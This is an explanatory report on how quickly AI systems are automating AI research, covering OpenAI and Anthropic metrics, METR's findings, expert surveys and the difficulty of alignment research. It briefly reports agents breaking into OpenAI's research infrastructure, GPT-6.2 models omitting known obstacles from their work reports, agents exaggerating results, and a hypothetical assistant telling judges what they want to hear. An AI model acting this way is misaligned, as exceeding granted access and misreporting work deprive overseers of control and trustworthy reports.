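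In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed what researchers asked for, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The scores therefore probably cover too little of the work that is hard to judge. It is usually easy to find out whether a program ran, but it may never become clear whether an agent picked the most informative experiment. The scores also don't show whether a completed task was worth doing.

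Some failures are not the agent's fault either, because researchers give vague or impossible instructions and the tools that agents use sometimes break.

### Ramez Naam's reading

The technology writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's September chart, which covered January to July, as flat, while OpenAI said it showed general improvement. In the November figures, which use a revised method, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Naam could still be right about the earlier months if most of that improvement came after July, or if the change of method made a large difference.

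In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, written after the November report, Naam estimates agents' 80% horizon, the task length beyond which their success rate falls below 80%. He gets about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for bad instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that convert a model's benchmark scores into a METR-style horizon are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

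Part of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take newcomers. Its 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours, but Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster, which would reduce the horizon to 24 minutes. That is fairly close to 16 minutes, though OpenAI's October models are newer than Mythos Preview and should have done better.

A rough calculation suggests how OpenAI could report rapid improvement while Naam sees little improvement. It fits METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's four published rates, assuming that tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

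| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The second row is much less certain than the first because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups, but it is close to Naam's estimate.

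If the pattern is real, agents began to complete longer tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. The effect on research depends on the cause. Failures from vague instructions would matter little, since people could write better ones. If agents make careless mistakes on one short task in five, researchers have to check everything, which takes time they could spend on work only they can do.

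### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The term matches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, so a person still supervises the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they could have the same errors as the ratings from OpenAI's classifier.

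In September the company also said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. The index alone gives no reason to expect one. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and without supervision, all the work together would go at most 1.35 times as fast, though AI help with the other 74% would add to that.

METR has since published a higher estimate in a report of 5 November, summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged more broadly that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

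Estimates had been rising for weeks before this. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the one for Haiku 5.5. A system card is the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes models Anthropic has not released. METR also thought Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

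METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. So Anthropic's statement that AI had not doubled its pace could still have been true in October, but barely.

These findings count against the view that hard tasks will hold AI progress at its old pace. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, and the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Progress still nearly doubled, which may be because, as Paleka argues, people with good taste could get much more done with faster help.

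Staff reported much bigger gains for themselves than METR found for the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers this very weak evidence. Even if the figure were right, doing about half of the work 12 times faster while the rest took as long as before would speed up the company's work as a whole by only 1.9 times, according to Amdahl's law.

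The 1.9 figure is itself open to doubt for several reasons. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. thezvi and Naam point out that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, and a company can catch up partly by using what others have already found to work.

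The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training runs did not grow faster than before. These claims can both be true, because a company also spends money on staff, data and the many experiments before a training run. If both are true, AI's share could be well below 80%.

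Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish said that publishing exactly what causes the speed-up would help other developers speed up too. Naam called the redactions irresponsible. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that progress is speeding up. However, METR takes no payment for its evaluations and reached its own conclusions.

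### OpenAI's "High" rating for self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs before release. It rates dangerous capabilities, including AI self-improvement, as High or Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is rated High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of that would be an agent better than any human research scientist, or developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI may have changed the wording since.

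OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold, the first model it has released that does, and that the related model GPT-6.2 Sol does not. thezvi quotes the descriptions of five tests behind this assessment:

- Internal Research Debugging: find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs.
- KernelGen 1P: write a small program that does a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip, with the same output.
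- NanoGPT: reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy.
- PostTrainBench Lite: improve a trained model at a given task within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- MLE-Bench Revised: build a machine learning model from competition data and make predictions on new examples.

GPT-6.2 Astra improved greatly on NanoGPT, but its scores fell on some of OpenAI's tests. According to thezvi, the five tests are inadequate alone but adequate when combined with OpenAI's experience using the model.

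In all five tests, someone else chose the model's goal, and its answer can be compared with a measured result or a known cause. A model could do very well on them without being able to tell a promising research programme from a dull one. Such tests suit a threshold that compares the model with a research engineer, who also works mostly on problems set by others. The High rating is therefore evidence about the lower part of the ladder that Toner and colleagues describe, but provides very little evidence about the top.

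Good test scores also don't guarantee good work inside the company. One of the five tests is making small programs run faster. In the November figures, OpenAI's agents succeeded least at writing inference code, a related kind of work. An engineer who adds such a program to a live product also has to make it work with the rest of the product, which the test doesn't cover.

OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. One danger OpenAI describes in the system card is that a model gives researchers a misleading account of an experiment, and they base later decisions on it.

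### From agents to better models

OpenAI's November report distinguishes the inputs to research, the process that turns them into capabilities, and the outputs, which are better models. The table presents the report's figures in that order.

| Stage | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Agents' working time per researcher per day | From 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days |
| Process | Code shipped per contributor | Several times the level before 2025 |
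| Process | Experiments per active experimenter | In August 2026, the highest since records began in January 2025 |
| Process | Two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | From 23% to 46% |
| Output | OpenAI's version of the ECI | 16.4 points a year since August 2025 |

The figure for code comes from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. For comparison with the last row, Epoch AI's own index has been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024. Agents worked 11 times as much, yet progress was at most about 17% faster. Even that difference may not be real, since OpenAI says its models score higher on OpenAI's version of the index than on Epoch AI's.

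Some of the drop between input and output comes from how the inputs are measured. Eight hours of an agent's running time can include much waiting and repetition, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. A researcher with 16 agents cannot read everything they produce. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, because a careful researcher may replace 500 lines with 50.

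Improvements in AI models also lag behind the use of agents to build them. OpenAI completed much of the work on GPT-6 Astra before agent use reached its October level, so the full effect of these agents may appear only in models released in 2027. Software shows a similar gap between activity and output, however, even though its products reach users much sooner. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

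Demirer and colleagues studied ordinary software, so their result doesn't show how much AI speeds up AI research. But a team that writes code nearly three times as fast still has to decide what to build, test it and make sure the parts fit together. These steps need not be hard in the way original research is, and some are slow simply because a person has to do them.

### Computing power and the safety pauses

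A gap between inputs and outputs would also appear if agents could do every task but the company had too few chips. For example, a research team's agents might prepare twenty good experiments a day when its chips can run only five. The team would still run only five a day if better agents prepared a hundred.

OpenAI says computing power limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. It also warns that the number of experiments rose while its supply of computing power was growing, so agents may explain only part of the increase. In a survey it published in November, 101 research staff said what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Staff would give up a smaller share of computing power than of headcount, which suggests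 that computing power was already the scarcer resource.

Computing power that runs agents is not available for experiments. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and the top tenth by usage each used $23,000 or more.

Research taste still matters when chips are scarce. A team with twenty possible experiments and enough chips for five has to choose among them, and choosing well matters more when each run takes a lot of computing power. More chips would help a team that has good ideas waiting, but would do little for one that has run out of them. Company records don't separate these cases, because chips, agents and experiments all increased together. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion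 because it changed its mind about these limits several times during the study.

The safety pauses of 2026 complicate the comparison further. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had broken into its research infrastructure during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and computing power for this kind of training fell sharply. Measured by chips, most of the Astra training runs between 20 July and 6 August were tests of the new safety and security measures.

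More restrictions followed on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, the company paused any work with the model that did not meet its new security rules. Over the next week, OpenAI's use of chips for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Its use for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. Total use in these workloads therefore fell by only about 2%, so the large cut to work on OpenAI's best model would be hard to see in the total.

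Even a short delay in releasing a model can look like a slowdown in a capability index. If a new model scores 8 points higher than the last and is released six months after it, the index rises at 16 points a year. If a safety review delays the same model by a month, the rate falls to 13.7 points a year, although no research task has become harder.

The working time that OpenAI recorded for safety and alignment research also rose, by 77% from January to September, through new hires and researchers who switched from other work. It grew faster after the July incident. The switches left fewer people to judge ideas for making models more capable, a task that OpenAI's staff say they do better than AI.

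Naam's comparison of June with October spans these events. Agents that lose access to websites or tools will fail some tasks they could complete before, and researchers who have to set up secure environments may give them different work. OpenAI has not published success rates for the restricted work separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the slow growth in reliability came from the new rules. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, which will make the figures for the end of 2026 just as hard to interpret.

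## What surveyed experts and forecasters expect

Company records cover only what has already happened, so estimates of how long research will stay hard for AI depend partly on people's judgement. In surveys, AI researchers have predicted that mathematical and scientific research will be among the last tasks AI learns. AI has since solved famous mathematics problems decades earlier than those researchers forecast, but it has not yet shown that it can do good AI research alone.

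### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks a smaller group when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance of this at 50%.

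| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is the source for the 2016 dates, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the source for those from the next two surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the last survey, which took place in December 2024 but was not published until September 2026. The dates for that survey are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

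Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year. A separate survey in late 2019 also gave 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022). The date then moved 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year. Researchers may have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of what it still had to learn.

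Even the newest answers date from December 2024, when the best model on METR's chart had a time horizon of less than an hour and no AI system had solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

The surveys also asked about the argument that a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years once AI does nearly all research and development. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. In 2023, respondents gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of machines being able to do every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. These figures were the same in 2016, although the date by which respondents expected machines to be able to do every task had changed a lot.

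### Research near the end of the list

The 2023 survey included 39 specific tasks. Each respondent estimated when four of them would become feasible, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, even if the laboratory chose not to. Six tasks were forecast to take more than ten years to reach a 50% chance of being feasible.

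| Task | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 27 |
| Prove theorems that today's top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 |

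Five of the six are research tasks. Respondents expected AI to be able to wire a house before it could write a good machine learning paper. Erdil's evolutionary account predicts the opposite order.

These dates don't fit the table of survey results very well. The date for solving a mathematics problem, 27 years from 2023, is 2050. That is three years after the date for every task, even though solving the problem is itself a task. Different groups answered the two questions, so no one may have contradicted themselves, but the dates are clearly too rough for a difference of a few years to mean much.

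AI Impacts (2022) also asks survey respondents how many years it will be until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could fully take over the job of AI researcher. It asks the same about truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. Owen (2024) notes in *Automation of AI R&D* that researchers' predictions about automation ranged from years to centuries, but they agreed more on AI research being among the harder jobs to automate.

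In 2023, respondents also named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). People know the difficult parts of their own work better than those of other people's work, so AI researchers might overestimate how hard their own field is to automate.

### Why jobs come decades after tasks

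Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every task 69 years before they could do every job. In 2024 the gap was 56 years. This is puzzling because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap exists, but they suggest several possible causes.

Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs came after questions about four particular jobs, and thinking about what a surgeon does may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when they read the word "occupation".

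Others may have estimated when employers would actually use the machines, although both questions told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The two are easy to confuse. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the date for jobs as requiring economic deployment, which the survey explicitly excluded.

How the question was asked also affected the date for tasks. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents fixed years and asked for the probability by each one, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for the years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. The published date of 2047 gives the two equal weight. The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the change in the published date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

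AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. The 2023 survey answers, pooled across the questions about tasks and jobs, imply a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### Interviews about research work

For Epoch AI's 2024 study, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. All expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, such as writing and debugging code, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They considered high-level planning crucial to a project's success, though it takes up relatively little of a researcher's time. They thought AI would first have to become more reliable, plan open-ended work, reason deeply and over long contexts, and produce something new.

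The interviewees disagreed about how much AI would help with the easier part of their work. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two others expected only modest help, and one called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. That limit already looks too low, because if METR's central estimates are right, AI had sped up Anthropic's overall progress by about 70% by the autumn of 2026, and many individual researchers must have gained more. The interviewees' view of which tasks are harder has held up better, since OpenAI's specialists still mostly credit people with the core ideas behind new models.

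A second set of interviews assumed that AI could do research. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined that their company had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each with the employee's skills but thinking 30 times as fast. In this scenario, the company had 900 times as much research labour, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate.

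The surveyed experts estimated that 900 times the labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were. Most saw the time needed to run experiments as the main limit, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. By Amdahl's law, a 2-fold speed-up would mean that more labour can't shorten about half of research time, while a 20-fold speed-up would mean that it can't shorten about 5%.

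The researchers disagreed mostly about how much better a large group of fast thinkers could choose its experiments. One thought that people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better selection could help a lot. They also disagreed about whether small experiments could replace large ones. A coding agent makes it easy to try an idea on a small model, but some methods work only on large ones. For example, one researcher said that training on human preferences might not have improved GPT-2, even though it worked on GPT-3.

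Forethought found its interviewees through its authors' professional contacts and says that they best represent people who expect fairly fast progress. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on a broader set of interviews, held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

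### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events in many fields) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives results from April and May 2026. The survey defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

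The panel also predicted METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. Experts expected the longest horizon by the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May. Naam puts the model's horizon at four hours, which already exceeds all three forecasts.

The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. That is close to METR's average since 2019 but much slower than the recent pace of doubling about every four months, which would have led to a horizon of 6.4 hours by the end of the year. The experts may have relied on the longer-term average, or expected the recent speedup to end. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

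Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a panel's forecasts of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The top quarter of experts gave 81% and the bottom quarter 30%. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude, appears to meet this condition 14 years early.

The average expert on the panel expected 23% of panellists to choose a scenario of rapid progress as the closest match to the world of 2030, according to a correction in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Wladawsky-Berger reports the figure as the average expert's probability for that scenario. But an expert could be sure that the scenario would not happen and still expect 23% of colleagues to choose it.

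### Individual forecasts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI research to be automated much sooner than the median expert does. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), he gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading model would be able to train its own successor without people, and a 30% chance for 2027.

Clark mainly argues that most AI research is less creative than it sounds. Researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. He points to an Anthropic test in which a model speeds up the training code for a small language model. The average speed-up rose from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

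Clark gives lower odds for 2027 because he thinks research also needs some creativity, which AI had not yet shown in a major way when he wrote. The proofs announced since are stronger evidence of creativity than he had then, though he warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI. If no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency.

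The AI Futures forecasters, whose model depends heavily on research taste, shortened their timelines in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, as now expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. His reason is new evidence about the pace of AI progress, mainly METR's report on Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes similar changes by others who had read the report. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, thinks very rapid progress could begin very soon, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

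These forecasts are not independent, because one report prompted many of them and Anthropic withheld its most important evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR says that some of the evidence, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, and that the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence.

A September paper by 22 researchers on the prospect of an intelligence explosion is more tentative. According to Exame, some of its extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's trend implies a similar date. If time horizons doubled every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, they would reach about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work, by June 2028. This assumes that research projects behave like METR's software tasks, which are scored automatically.

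Karpathy was more cautious in an October 2025 interview with Patel, putting AGI about a decade away. He said agents still lacked several abilities, including remembering what people teach them and continuing to learn. He had also found coding agents of little use on a project whose code was unlike most of their training data. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable on problems that differ from their training data.

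### How the forecasts have done

The surveys have existed for long enough to compare some of their forecasts with events.

| Forecast | Expected | So far |
|---|---|---|
| High-school essays (2016 survey) | 2026 | Chatbots wrote them by 2023 |
| Theorems for top mathematics journals (2023 survey) | about 2045 | 2026 |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem (2023 survey) | about 2050 | 2026, with an expert steering |
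| A high-quality machine learning paper (2023 survey) | about 2042 | No convincing case yet |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 (2026 panel) | 3.4 hours | about 4 hours by May |

Some expert forecasts have expected AI too early, such as Hinton's prediction about radiologists. A fair test of whether experts tend to expect AI too late needs forecasts whose dates have passed, because a forecast for 2050 can be proved too late in 2026, but nobody will know whether it was too early until 2050. Still, an error of more than twenty years on research mathematics is too large for this difference in timing to explain.

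The order in which respondents in 2023 expected events is more informative than the dates they gave. They expected AI to write a good machine learning paper before it proved important theorems, and to prove such theorems before it solved famous open problems. This is roughly how the tasks rank in difficulty for people. But the mathematics came first, and experts rejected both of the agents' papers in the shadow evaluations. Ranking the tasks by how easily someone can check the result would have predicted the order better.

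### Who answers and who employs them

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied to its survey in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the later journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. Within each group, though, people who worry about AI, or who find such surveys silly, may still have replied at different rates from others.

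The 2024 survey probably includes too few staff of the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through conferences where those companies now publish less. Staff at these companies have used models that nobody outside has seen, and they expect far more from AI than outsiders do. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of Anthropic staff polled internally in August 2026 expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

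Anthropic's staff work with AI every day, so greater knowledge may explain part of this gap. But people who expect fast progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and those who own its shares gain if investors agree with them. Clark has such an interest too. That doesn't make his forecast wrong, and most of the evidence he cites is public, so readers can check it without trusting his motives. The predictions in METR's report on Anthropic are harder to check. Sceptics also have something to lose, because a critic who has doubted language models for a decade would be embarrassed to change sides.

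### Whether difficulty is the reason

People who expect slow progress do not all attribute it to the difficulty of high-skill work. Epoch AI's more pessimistic interviewees came closest, naming reliability, open-ended planning and new ideas among the obstacles. Forethought asked its interviewees to assume that AI was already as good at research as their colleagues, and they still expected computing power to limit progress. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey likewise thought that AI progress over the previous decade would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least if researcher effort or algorithmic progress had grown half as much.

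Karpathy and Marcus point to abilities that AI lacks on easy tasks as well as hard ones. For example, an assistant that forgets yesterday's instructions causes problems for both accountants and mathematicians. Many other researchers think current methods are missing something. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 52.4% said AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, and a breakthrough in memory, for example, would be different from learning to do research.

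The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that tested more directly how much AI's research ability affects forecasts of its progress. Superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, and AI forecasting experts gave 20%. The 8% estimate more than doubled, to 18%, for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, but these forecasters still thought such a speed-up unlikely.

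## Alignment research as a hard task, and alignment as a hard problem

Most of these forecasts concern research that makes AI more capable. AI companies also want AI systems to do alignment research, which could be hard in two ways. The alignment problem may be hard for anyone to solve, human or machine. Alignment research may also be hard for AI systems in particular. Fixing a dripping tap is an easy problem but a hard task for a robot. Predicting the shapes of proteins was a hard problem for about fifty years, yet the AI system AlphaFold largely solved it.

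### Four combinations

If alignment is an easy problem and AI is good at alignment research, a solution should come quickly. Developers could still do harm by giving a system a badly chosen goal, and people could misuse a system that does exactly what they ask.

If alignment is easy but AI is bad at researching it, human researchers can finish the work themselves, with little consequence beyond some delay.

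If alignment is hard but AI is good at researching it, AI might do decades of human work in a few years. The outcome would then depend on whether companies gave this work enough time and computing power, and whether they could tell good results from bad ones.

The most dangerous case is one in which alignment is a hard problem and AI is bad at researching it. People would then have to solve it at human speed, perhaps while AI was speeding up capability research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls this a recipe for disaster unless developers hold capabilities back.

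Alignment may be hard partly because people cannot easily tell whether they have succeeded, which would also make it hard to train AI to do alignment research. A badly aligned AI system would be a poor alignment researcher, however capable it was.

### Sammy Martin's scale

Nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is. In *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, Sammy Martin describes ten possible levels of difficulty, each defined by what would be enough to solve the problem.

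| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without special precautions |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Human feedback supplemented by feedback from AI |
| 4 | Methods that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | The same, with AI systems researching better methods of supervision |
| 6 | Tools that detect signs of deception inside a model |
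| 7 | Contained experiments on potentially catastrophic systems |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of today's AI |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

At levels 1 to 3, developers can test a system and correct its mistakes. From level 4, Martin assumes that a capable system trained on human feedback has probably learned to please its judges. He imagines an assistant that answers accurately whenever someone can check, but tells its judges what they would like to hear when nobody can check yet, such as when they ask whether a new policy will raise the budget deficit. From level 8, methods that work on weaker systems fail on stronger ones, and developers may have only one chance to get alignment right.

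Both making progress and checking it require more resources at higher levels. Good scores on honesty benchmarks may be enough evidence at the bottom of the scale, but near the top, even a long simulation of real use, combined with inspection of the model's internals, could be falsely reassuring.

AI's skill at research matters most directly at level 5, but it could help at other levels. Martin adds that if AI automates alignment research, the level that matters is the one needed to align the AI doing the research. That AI could be much less capable than the systems it helps to align. Carlsmith likewise recommends aiming first for what the alignment researcher Jan Leike calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building it is no harder than aligning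 a superintelligence, and probably much easier.

The scale also suggests that a harder alignment problem would require research that AI is worse at. Much of the work at levels 6 and 7 is experiments, while at level 8 it is theory that researchers cannot safely test on the systems it is about.

### Why capabilities can advance without alignment

Even if AI systems were hopeless at alignment research, the Epoch Capabilities Index could keep rising, because a developer can make a model better at coding without knowing how it would behave if nobody could supervise it. The difficulty of alignment research therefore affects capability progress only indirectly, when developers choose to wait for safer methods or governments require them to. The longer alignment research takes, the longer they would have to wait. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were voluntary waits of this kind.

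Poor alignment can also make AI less useful for capability research. If an agent exaggerates its results, as both agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval did, the people who rely on it have to check its work. Companies have commercial reasons to fix such faults, but they can fix the ones they notice in today's agents without learning how to align systems much more capable than people.

Besides the feedback loop in capability research, Carlsmith describes one for safety, in which people use trustworthy AI to get better at making more capable AI safe. He worries most that the capability loop will speed up while alignment research still depends on people, who are few and work slowly.

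### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith thinks some alignment research will be much easier for AI than the rest, and he sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only have to check whether a number has improved, such as how often a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Much alignment research is of this type. For example, a researcher might claim to have found the part of a model that represents lying, and others could test the claim by altering that part and seeing how the model's answers change.

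In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle much, so people have to think and argue. Carlsmith's examples from outside AI are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. An example from alignment is an argument about what goals a superintelligence would develop, made before anyone has built a system like one.

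The distinction depends on how the work can be checked, so research can require deep conceptual thought and still not count as conceptual. General relativity, for example, changed how physicists thought about space and time, but astronomers could test its predictions during an eclipse.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people have been good at judging similar work in biology and physics. He also thinks automating it could help with conceptual alignment research. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to judge difficult work, such as having two AI systems debate an argument in front of a person. An experimenter could hide a known flaw in the argument and measure how often the person finds it with and without the debate. If a method worked in many such tests, people would have some reason to trust it on arguments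 whose flaws nobody knows.

It is unclear how far such methods can go. Carlsmith doubts they would enable average online gig workers to judge new research in string theory. The best human experts might be in the same position when judging research by AI far ahead of them.

### How sound research could produce a false assurance

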